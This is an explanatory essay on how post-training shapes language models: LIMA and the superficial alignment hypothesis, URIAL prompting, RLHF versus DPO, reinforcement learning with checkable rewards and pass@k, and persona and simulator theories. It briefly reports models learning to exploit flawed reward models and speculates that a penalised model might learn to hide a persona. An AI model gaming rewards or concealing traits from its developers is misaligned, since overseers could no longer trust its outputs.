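By default, GPT-3 tended to answer requests with more requests. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how little further training could change such a default. They trained a base model to imitate 1,000 example replies, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They also proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". In the frog example, the base model could already write both the list of exercises and the story, and post-training would only have to make it choose the story.

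If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough. But pretraining might supply most of an ability even if it takes many examples to bring it out.

### A thousand examples

The team started from LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters. They took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote 200 more themselves. The requests varied, but the replies were all in the style of a helpful assistant. For instance, the team threw out forum answers written in the first person. The 1,000 examples came to about 750,000 tokens.

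Crowd workers then compared the model's replies to 300 test prompts with those of commercial systems. They judged LIMA's reply equal or better in 43 per cent of cases against GPT-4, 46 per cent against Anthropic's Claude, 58 per cent against Google's Bard and 65 per cent against text-davinci-003, OpenAI's first large customer model with full RLHF. They preferred GPT-4's reply in the remaining 57 per cent of its comparisons with LIMA.

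In tests on a smaller LLaMA model, training on 2,000 varied Stack Exchange questions gave better replies than training on 2,000 wikiHow articles, where every request is a "how to" question. Removing the quality filters lowered the score by half a point on a six-point scale. Using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the replies. Variety, which was not on Langford's list, seems to have mattered more than quantity here, although the two websites also differ in other ways.

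LIMA was fine-tuned on 1,000 single-turn examples, yet it could hold a conversation of sorts, failing in 15 of 42 replies. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations to the examples and trained the base model again, the new model failed in one of 46. Thirty conversations seem too few to teach a model to converse from scratch.

### What raters miss

The 43 per cent figure is much weaker evidence about LIMA's knowledge. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned base models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's replies. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the best model's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, broad training of this kind did not improve on the base models and sometimes made them worse. When asked to compare two methods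 of reinforcement learning, ChatGPT and the imitation model both wrote an introduction, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly right while the imitation model's was completely wrong.

Some invented figures show how a large gap in ability can disappear from the ratings. Suppose one model gets 50 per cent of hard questions right and another gets 20 per cent. If only one test prompt in ten is hard, and raters notice a wrong answer half the time, the better model's net advantage from being right is

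0.1 × (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.015

or 1.5 per cent of comparisons. A more pleasant tone could easily outweigh that.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) reports an extreme case of a judge preferring the less accurate model. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the LIMA copy got 14.7 per cent right and the mathematics copy 46.5 per cent. When GPT-4o compared the answers using the LIMA study's instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4 per cent of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24 per cent. On questions that required combining several facts, however, GPT-4o mostly preferred the more accurate copy.

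These results weaken LIMA's main evidence, but they don't all count against its hypothesis. Gudibande and colleagues found that broad fine-tuning changed a model's style but left its knowledge roughly unchanged, which is what the hypothesis predicts.

### Token by token

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined how tuning changes a model's next-token probabilities. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 requests, always picking its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the reply so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model chose next.

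For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the base model also ranked that token first at 77.7 per cent of positions, and among its top three at 92.2 per cent. The tokens outside the top three were often words that set the tone, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or parts of refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot". In an answer about the Chihuahua, the name of the breed and most of the facts about its size were the base model's first choice. The two models differed most at the start of a reply. After an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could continue with the answer.

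The agreement is less complete than 77.7 per cent may suggest. At every position, the base model was given the tuned model's preceding words, even where it would have chosen different ones. If it had a 77.7 per cent chance of agreeing at each token, independently, it would write the same ten tokens in a row only about 8 per cent of the time (0.777^10). A small share of changed tokens can also be hard to find. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that a weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95 per cent of the time, but working out which of its other moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated.

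Lin and colleagues therefore tried to produce the tuned behaviour without further training. Their prompt, called URIAL, contains a description of a helpful and responsible assistant and three example exchanges. It is 1,011 tokens long, much shorter than the 14 conversations that Askell and colleagues used in 2021. Each example reply has a friendly opening, a numbered list where appropriate and a closing summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

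With a plain template and no examples, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 2.90. URIAL raised this to 4.33, and Meta's tuned chat version scored 4.47, so the prompt closed 91 per cent of the gap. Two stronger base models did better with the prompt than their official tuned versions did. The prompt also avoided some damage from tuning. With it, the base model Mistral-7B answered correctly that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, while the tuned Mistral answered that it had not. Open models still did poorly on mathematics and programming, with or without tuning, and Lin and colleagues accept that such tasks may need training.

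Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with more models on MT-Bench, a test with a follow-up question after each request (*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*). Prompting usually scored lower than tuning. GPT-4's base model with URIAL scored 7.96 out of 10 on the first requests and 5.04 on the follow-ups, compared with 8.96 and 9.03 for the public version of GPT-4. The follow-up score was low partly because the prompt's examples all stop after one exchange. Adding a second exchange to each example raised a Llama model's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44.

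URIAL's success also came partly from how its developers picked tokens. They always took the most likely token, after penalizing those that had already appeared. With these settings and no prompt, a Mistral base model scored 6.61 on the opening requests, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Repetition and unlucky token choices seem to explain much of why base models look incapable.

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) found that a single reply from a tuned model often combines useful points that the base model spreads over several attempts. On disputed questions, the base model usually answered yes or no, while the tuned model more often gave both sides. When given examples and hints about what to include, base models wrote replies that were about as similar to a tuned model's replies as those replies were to each other. This evidence is weaker because the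 hints gave away part of the content.

### Replies without requests

One would expect the pairing of requests with replies to be the whole point of supervised fine-tuning. Hewitt and colleagues removed it. They took about 1,000 examples from LIMA, replaced every request with an empty string, and trained models on the replies alone:

ordinary loss = −log p(reply, given the request)

response-only loss = −log p(reply, given nothing)

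The resulting models still answered requests. An automatic judge preferred the response-only version of Llama 2 to the ordinary fine-tuned version 43.3 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean they were equally good. It preferred the base model to the fine-tuned version 2.4 per cent of the time.

To explain this, Hewitt and colleagues checked whether a model assigns a higher probability to the right reply to a request than to a good reply to a different request. The Llama 2 base model did so 80.4 per cent of the time and the tuned model 77.4 per cent, so the base model could already match replies to requests about as well as the tuned one. It had trouble answering because it gave other kinds of text a higher probability than either reply.

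Suppose that after the frog request, a base model gives a weight of 900 to another list of exercises, 9 to the story and 0.01 to a well-written recipe. The story's share is about 1 per cent. Suppose training on replies then multiplies the weight of anything that sounds like an assistant by 1,000, whatever the request. The weights become 900, 9,000 and 10, and the story's share rises to 91 per cent. The base model already gave the story 900 times the weight of the recipe, and the training added no connection between the story and the request.

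In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) found much the same with newer models and human raters. They also trained models on refusals without the dangerous requests that had prompted them. These models refused dangerous requests almost as often as models trained on requests and refusals together, so they must already have been able to recognise such requests. But training on pairs did help models get details right. When requests had several requirements, a Llama model trained on pairs met 77 per cent of the requirements, and one trained on replies alone met 69 per cent. For example, when asked for exam questions with keywords in brackets after each one, the model trained on replies alone put the keywords before the questions.

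A base model can learn to attempt many kinds of task from training on only one kind. Hewitt and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 571 poems, each paired with a request to write it. When they asked the model how the American states got their names, it answered in ordinary prose. Its replies were clearly worse than those of the version trained on LIMA's varied examples, but they beat them 22.9 per cent of the time. A version trained only on mathematics problems did so 23.7 per cent of the time. Training on chess games failed, and that model answered the question about the states with chess moves.

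Finally, without any training, they multiplied the base model's probabilities by those from three handwritten rules: make the reply more likely to end as it gets longer, raise or lower the probabilities of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts, and penalise tokens that have already appeared. With these rules, Llama 2 won 24.4 per cent of comparisons. The rules contain nothing about cooking or geography and don't depend on what the user asked.

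One objection is that the base models may already have seen training examples for assistants, since developers increasingly include such text in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama 2, but they got similar results with OLMo, an open model whose developers had not deliberately included such examples. Some might still have come in with ordinary web pages.

### More examples, better mathematics

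Raghavendra and colleagues argue that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. They fine-tuned several families of base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or questions that combine facts. Scores kept rising, roughly according to

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a number fitted for each model and task. If b were 5, for example, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by 10^(1/5), or about 1.6.

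They then sorted the mistakes on the mathematics problems and the questions that combine facts by type. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, which fits the hypothesis. Reasoning mistakes kept falling with more examples, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a few examples are enough.

The extra examples may not have taught the models any new mathematics. An and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, which is closely related to the model that scored 46.5 per cent after fine-tuning on 1,000 mathematics examples. Without fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 scored 55.7 per cent when its prompt included eight worked solutions. The set-ups differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the gain from those 1,000 examples came from getting the model to write out its working.

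### Retraining the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of the change was superficial. A transformer's last step turns a list of numbers, h, which represents the text so far, into a score for every token:

scores = W × h

The team kept the rest of a base model fixed and retrained only W, so that the model's probabilities matched those of the tuned version as closely as possible. This can change which tokens the model makes more likely in a given situation, but not how it identifies the situation. They called any improvement from this retraining superficial.

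Their results for the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters also include the prompt from Lin and colleagues and fine-tuning on the LIMA examples:

| Version of Llama 2 | Mathematics problems solved | Truthful and informative answers | Harmfulness score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 3.84 |
| With the URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 41% | 1.29 |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 42% | 4.63 |
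| Last layer retrained | 14.0% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Meta's tuned chat version | 23.0% | 68% | 1.00 |

Retraining the last layer reproduced all of the improvement in safety. Averaged over this model and a larger one, it reproduced 78 per cent of the improvement in truthfulness and 58 per cent in mathematics. The prompt that had closed 91 per cent of the gap in graded quality closed only 6 per cent of the gap in mathematics for the smaller model, but 43 per cent for the larger one. Fine-tuning on LIMA's examples made the model more harmful. Very few of those examples are refusals, so the model mostly learned to comply, as InstructGPT did when asked about shoplifting.

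In one problem, a customer buys pastries for $204, $160 and $330. The base model ignored the quantities and added up the prices per dozen. With its last layer retrained, it set out the problem properly but gave the total as $894. The chat version gave the correct answer, $694. Given the chat version's reply up to that total, the base model would have written 8 instead of 6 as the first digit. Lin and colleagues' method counts this as a single changed token, but it decides whether the answer is right.

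Chen and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap reflects deeper changes in reasoning and in the use of context. Their experiment shows that adjusting the last layer isn't enough, but a change deeper in the network could still be small. For example, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, raised an already tuned model's mathematics score from 76 to 91 per cent by training 13 numbers.

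### The shortest program that works

By then, researchers were using "superficial" to mean at least three things: that a few examples are enough, that a few changed parameters are enough, or that a prompt is enough. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put all three on one scale by asking how many bits somebody has to add to a model. For a task T and a target score δ, they define

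C(T, δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest such program when it may use the model θ

The difference between the two lengths is the amount of information the model contains about the task at that score. The hypothesis is then that, for many useful tasks, a program would have to be very long to score well without the model but can be short if it can call the model.

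No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so the team built working programs of several kinds and measured their lengths. Some contained a prompt, some contained examples and fine-tuned the model on them when run, and some contained changes to the model's parameters. The team ignored the size of standard software libraries. They used the model itself to compress any text in the program, which makes a token with probability p cost

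−log₂ p bits

This is the same penalty as in pretraining, in different units, so examples to which the model already assigns high probability add few bits. If LIMA's 750,000 tokens took an average of 2 bits each (an invented figure), they would add 1.5 million bits, or about 190 kilobytes.

The team tested three open models with public training data, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two sizes of Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion). Without help, the pretrained versions solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the larger Olmo 3's score to 72.2 per cent. A program that small can't hold much arithmetic, so nearly all of the ability behind the higher score must already have been in the model. For the smaller Olmo 3, a program of 3,992 bits raised its score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures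 overlap with a reference translation.

Further improvement required much larger programs. The largest Olmo 3 reached 78.4 per cent on GSM8K with a program of about 151 kilobytes, and even the longest programs hardly improved on that. SmolLM3 kept improving until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the entire model.

The required program length depends on the target score, which accounts for most of the disagreement. Zhou, Lin and their colleagues had found short programs that reach good scores. Raghavendra and colleagues had found that better scores take more examples, and so longer programs. Both findings can be true of the same model and task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore decline to name a length below which a change counts as superficial. They also object to using the last layer as the test of superficiality, because retraining it gave programs that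 were longer than necessary and still scored poorly.

The team also compared models at different stages of training. With random weights, the best program they could find for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 solved 1.1 per cent of the mathematics problems. With the pretrained model, the best solved 67.6 per cent, but reaching that score needed a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. So pretraining made the high score possible, and post-training cut how much a user has to add by a factor of hundreds. Someone who types a bare question adds almost nothing, which is why the tuned model seems so much more capable.

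The comparison makes post-training look somewhat better than it should, because the developers of both models had included training data for GSM8K and for the team's test of instruction following. The measured lengths are upper limits, since a shorter program might exist. The team could not measure how long a program would have to be without a model, so the claim that these tasks are complex in themselves rests on common sense.

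Even allowing for these limits, the results don't account for everything that later training adds. The best program for the pretrained SmolLM3 solved 58.4 per cent of the mathematics problems, even though the team had tried retraining every parameter on 395,000 examples. The finished SmolLM3 solved 82.8 per cent. If the pretrained version was the one saved after the first stage of training, as in most of the team's experiments, its developers went on to train it on another 3.2 trillion tokens before post-training began. They then used tens of billions of tokens in post-training, compared with LIMA's 750,000.

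## 2023 to 2026: what reinforcement learning adds

LIMA became a fairly good assistant through imitation alone, yet the developers of the strongest assistants kept using reinforcement learning. Langford makes two remarks in *An AI Miracle Malcontent* that bear on this choice. He says that a question can have many good answers, and that training indirectly through a reward model shouldn't help.

Imitation training penalises good answers that differ from the one in the training data. Suppose a model gives four equally good replies a probability of 25 per cent each, and the data contains only one of them. Every reply the model writes is good, but its imitation loss on that example is still 1.39 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.25), and training lowers the loss by taking probability away from the other three. A reward model can avoid this penalty by giving all four replies the same score.

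The detour ought to be a handicap because of a theorem called the data processing inequality:

if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I(X; Y) is how much information Y carries about X. A summary of a witness's statement, for example, can't contain more information about the event than the statement does. In RLHF, X is what people want, Y is the record of their choices and Z is the reward model. A choice between two replies carries at most one bit, so 10,000 choices carry at most 10,000 bits about people's tastes. The reward model can then score a million new replies, but no person has judged any of them, so the scores add no information about people's tastes beyond what the choices contained.

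### Two routes that should tie

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, set out to explain why the detour helps. They compared it with direct training on the choices, using a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) had introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The method starts from the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, in which each reply's old probability is multiplied by e^(reward ÷ β), and turns it round:

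reward = β × log(new probability ÷ old probability) + a constant for each request

Any tuned language model therefore implies a set of rewards. Suppose tuning has doubled the probability of one reply and halved that of another. With β at 1, their implied rewards differ by log 4, or 1.39, so the predicted share of people who would choose the first reply is 80 per cent. Direct training adjusts the language model until such predictions fit the recorded choices, without a separate reward model.

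Swamy and colleagues prove that both routes end at the same language model under two conditions. Training must reach the best possible result each time, and every reward model the longer route could learn must correspond to a language model the direct route could learn, and vice versa. Finding the rewards that best fit the choices and converting them into probabilities then gives the same result as finding the probabilities whose implied rewards fit best. The second condition is plausible because developers usually build the reward model and the language model from the same network.

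In practice the longer route did better. The team trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts from people's choices between summaries. Both routes used the same starting model, human choices, training algorithm and number of steps. On the longer route, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair to learn from. GPT-4o judged the results, and the longer route's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whether the team used all the human choices or only a fraction of them.

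### Judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations and found none of them adequate. Fresh samples are labeled by a reward model trained only on the old choices, which weakens some researchers' argument that the samples help because a model may learn more from its own current output than from old replies by other models. Others had argued that direct training lets the model drift too far from its starting point, but both routes here used the same penalty for drifting.

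Extra pairs might also make the search easier even if they contain no new information, just as filling in a few more squares makes a sudoku easier even when it already has only one solution. The team nearly tripled the training set with additional posts and saw almost no improvement. They also tested whether reward models simply make better use of varied data. When all the summaries came from a single model, the longer route still gave some improvement.

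Another explanation, that reward models generalise better, was true but incomplete. The reward models predicted held-out choices better than the directly trained language models did, but both had started as the same network and learned from the same data, so the difference itself still had to be explained.

They kept the explanation that judging a reply is easier to learn than writing one, which they call a generation-verification gap. Checking a route through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding the route requires the right turn at every junction. Similarly, a reward model gives one score to a finished reply, but a language model has to pick each token before the rest of the reply exists, so its probabilities must reflect how the reply is likely to turn out.

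Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple rules than complicated ones. If people's choices follow a fairly simple rule, the reward model can learn it from limited data, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among the language models that score best under some simple rule. If each choice rules out half the remaining candidates, 20 choices are enough to single out one of a million scoring rules, but singling out one of 10^30 ways of writing takes 100. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits how much information the choices contain but not how hard it is to learn from them.

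If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested that in two ways. They cut the summaries to two words, so that the model hardly had to plan ahead, and the longer route improved the win rate by about one point at most. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that roughly counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the model's summary in the right order. A judge using this score has to know the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it. The longer route then brought no improvement, though a second pass of direct training still raised the score a little, so the models still had room to improve.

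These are good tests because their results could have contradicted the explanation. Still, a two-word summary also leaves less room for one model to outperform another, and all the experiments concern summaries. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

### From 2 per cent to 98

The formula that Rafailov and colleagues turned round also shows how a small preference can change a default. Let π_new be the ideal model it describes, and let Z(x) be the total of the weights it gives to all replies to request x. To see why no model does better, take any candidate model q. Its average reward minus the KL penalty works out as

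β × log Z(x) − β × D_KL( q ‖ π_new )

The candidate can't affect the first term. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals π_new.

Suppose a model answers the frog request with a story 2 per cent of the time and with something else, such as more exercises, the other 98 per cent. If stories earn a higher reward than everything else, their share in the ideal tuned model depends on the size of that advantage:

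| Reward advantage of a story | Share of replies that are stories |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 1 × β | 5% |
| 2 × β | 13% |
| 3 × β | 29% |
| 4 × β | 53% |
| 5 × β | 75% |
| 6 × β | 89% |
| 8 × β | 98% |

For example, if the advantage is 3β, the stories have a weight of 0.02 × e³, or 0.40, and everything else has a weight of 0.98. The stories' share of the total is then 0.40 ÷ 1.38, or 29 per cent.

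Each extra β multiplies the odds of a story by the same factor, about 2.7. Somebody who types the request once will probably still get exercises after the first two increases, so they will hardly notice a change. By 6β they will almost certainly get a story, and the model will seem fundamentally different, even though its ability to write stories may not have changed. A developer who plotted the logarithm of the odds would see a straight line and could have predicted when stories would become the usual response.

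With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, an advantage of 8β is 0.16 points, so raters would pick the story over the alternative only 54 per cent of the time. Even if real training goes only part of the way, it could turn a slight preference among raters into a common behaviour in the model.

Some good replies may be so unlikely that the model never produces them during training, so they are never rewarded. This limit matters more for solving hard problems than for changing the model's conversational style.

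### Rewards that a program can check

With o1 in 2024 and R1 in January 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning on a large scale to problems whose answers a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an experiment that trained a base model this way without any example replies. The prompt was a short transcript in which a user asks a question and an assistant thinks it through before answering. For each mathematics problem, the model wrote 16 attempts, and a program compared the final answers with the known one. For programming problems, a program ran the model's code on test cases. The training also rewarded the model for keeping to the format.

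The algorithm compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If only one of the 16 attempts is right, it gets an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong one gets −0.26. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

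The model's score on single attempts at AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its replies grew longer, and it more often went back over its work or tried another approach. In one sample it interrupts its algebra with "Wait, wait" and starts again. Its use of "wait" rose suddenly during training. The score also jumped at step 8,200, because DeepSeek had just doubled the maximum length of a reply to 65,536 tokens.

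DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these problems because a model trained against them for long learns to exploit their flaws, as happened in OpenAI's early work on summaries. But checkable rewards didn't produce a finished assistant. The model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing and general questions. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of conversational examples, more supervised fine-tuning, and reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because the model learned to exploit them when they were used for longer.

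### One success in a hundred

A rise from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent looks like a new ability. It could also mean that the base model could already solve many of these problems but rarely did. Researchers distinguish the two with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 1 per cent of single attempts (pass@1) has about a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). If training raises its pass@1 to 60 per cent, the user sees a large improvement, but pass@256 rises only from 92 to about 100 per cent.

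Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained with checkable rewards, testing both on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

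A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 10 to 90 per cent and lowers it on another from 2 per cent to zero. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 6 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

Lucky guesses don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the 25 school mathematics problems it solved least often, and found at least one answer with sound reasoning for 24 of the problems. Guessing is also close to impossible in programming, because the code has to pass every test. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes existing solutions more common without adding new ones. Imitation did add new solutions, since a model trained on worked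 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts.

### What the average hides

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, replied that a falling pass@256 doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. If a problem yields one success in eight attempts, its pass@256 is already close to 100 per cent. Further training on it can't raise that figure, but it keeps shifting the model's probability towards a few favoured solutions and away from rarer ones that other problems need. In their run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the last three quarters of training raised pass@1 on two hard tests from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent and lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

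They then followed the problems that the base model had failed 256 times out of 256. Early in training, the model became able to solve some of them, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the total it could solve fell. A problem with a success rate of one in 1,000 would also fail all 256 attempts 77 per cent of the time, so some of these problems may only have been very hard. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts gave a stronger result, lifting pass@256 above the base model's on the hard tests. Such training can only make wrong attempts less likely, which leaves more probability for all other attempts. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, or three more problems out of 30, but the gain on the other tests was half a point or less.

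The clearest case of a new ability comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which adapted an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The team invented a programming notation for the game, so no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each, and ordinary training with a pass-or-fail reward did not help. The team then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, and later switched back to pass or fail. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 per cent of attempts succeeded. The rate then rose sharply, and by the end the model solved all the puzzles.

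The way the training works may explain part of this suddenness. At a success rate of one in 1,000, only 1.6 per cent of groups of 16 attempts contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the rest. At a success rate of 1 per cent, 15 per cent of groups contain one, and at 10 per cent, 81 per cent do. Each success makes the next more likely, so learning speeds up even though the training stays the same. In related tests, trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and some new combinations, but did badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

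### When there is something to select

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, argue that the two sides had tested different problems. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic stories requiring two to ten operations, so they knew what pretraining had covered. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. When they trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, pass@128 rose on longer problems too, by up to 42 per cent. Training on much harder problems didn't work as well. The familiar mathematics tests that Yue and colleagues used resemble the problems pretraining had already covered, while the robot puzzles were too hard for the model to learn without partial credit.

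*Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) reports a similar limit. A model that had seen two operations only separately in pretraining did not learn to combine them, even after reinforcement learning. When pretraining included even a few combined examples, reinforcement learning could build on them.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, show what such selection looks like. They used arithmetic problems with invented symbols in place of numbers. In some problems the task was to find the result of a series of steps, which is easiest to do by working forwards. In others the result was given and the task was to find the starting number, which is easiest to do by working backwards. One copy of a model learned from forward solutions, one from backward solutions, and one from a random mixture. All three got about 80 per cent right before reinforcement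 learning. During reinforcement learning, accuracy on longer problems levelled off at about 60 per cent for the forward model and about 50 for the backward model, but passed 95 for the mixed model, which had learned to use each method where it fitted. The trained models also made fewer mistakes in carrying out a method, but none of them came up with a method that wasn't in the examples. The models had only 1.5 billion parameters, so this may not hold for the much larger systems that proved open mathematical conjectures in 2026.

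Making fewer errors at each step can amount to a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of success shrinks with every step of reasoning, as it did with every token of a 20-token answer. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 60 per cent of the time completes about one chain in 27,000, and has less than a 1 per cent chance of completing even one in 256 attempts. At 95 per cent a step, it completes more than a third of them. Whether training has sharpened old skills or added a new ability therefore depends on whether one looks at the steps or the final answers, and recognising this resolves much of the dispute.

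Reinforcement learning may do more than strengthen what a model already has. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 patterns of activity inside a network that had no measurable link to reasoning early in reinforcement learning but a clear one by the end. Many more patterns had been there from the start and only grew stronger.

How much reinforcement learning adds also depends on how much the model has already learned by imitation. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, had a model diagnose invented faults in AI training runs. Learning from 1,200 example answers raised its score on the harder faults from 31 to 79 out of 100. Reinforcement learning then added 0.22 points on familiar kinds of fault, too little to distinguish from chance, and 0.33 on unfamiliar ones.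 The model repeated most of its remaining mistakes in every attempt, so the algorithm had few differences between attempts to learn from.

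## 2022 to early 2026: where the assistant's character comes from

An assistant answers in a recognisable manner even when users ask about things that no trainer covered with an example or a reward, and its answers sometimes include details that nobody chose. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a Claude model running a vending-machine business that promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, like several earlier writers, explain this by saying that a language model writes as a persona, a character with its own knowledge, manner and aims. On this view, post-training selects one persona and adjusts it, and the model fills in the rest from the people and fictional characters in its pretraining text.

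### Simulators and role play

Before chatbots, people who wrote about the risks of advanced AI mostly discussed three designs: an agent that pursues a goal without further instructions, a genie that carries out orders, and an oracle that answers questions. According to *Janus Simulators*, a commentary published on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the pseudonymous writer janus argued in the September 2022 essay "Simulators" that GPT models were none of these.

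janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern how everything moves but have no goals. A model that continues a detective story has to write both the thief's plan and the detective's. The two characters want opposite things, and the model's training gives it no reason to favour either, because the loss depends only on how well it predicts the text. Questions about what the system wants therefore apply to whichever character it is writing. A better predictor need not write cleverer characters either, since predicting a fool well means predicting foolish remarks.

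In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues described the same thing as role play. This let them use everyday words such as "believes" and "wants" for the character without applying them to the network. In one of their examples, a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object, and the user tries to guess it. A person would have chosen an object at the start, but the model need not have, because it only has to give answers that fit the transcript so far. If the user gives up and regenerates the final answer several times, the model may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers.

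### A character with gaps

When a prompt asks for Sherlock Holmes, the model can draw on the many pages written about him. When developers first wanted a helpful AI assistant, no such writing existed for that character. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argued that developers had to invent the character and gave the models very little information about it. A description such as "polite, helpful and accurate" doesn't specify whether the assistant gets bored, what it thinks of its makers or whether it minds being switched off, so the model has to make up an answer when a user asks.

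In the discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist adds that most and perhaps all of the noticeable qualities of today's assistants came either from people's early choices, perhaps thoughtless ones, or from models filling in details that nobody had specified. One such choice was to have the assistant describe itself as a next-token predictor. nostalgebraist thinks this makes the character vaguer because the description is circular. Telling a model to write as "a system that predicts what it will say next" gives it no information about what to say.

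Later models can also learn from transcripts of earlier chatbots and arguments about their behaviour, which are now on the web. janus, replying to nostalgebraist, thinks these traces influence models more than any particular discussion of AI does. janus imagines models that imitate Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot. Developers could penalise every mention of Sydney, but a model might then learn to hide the resemblance instead of losing it.

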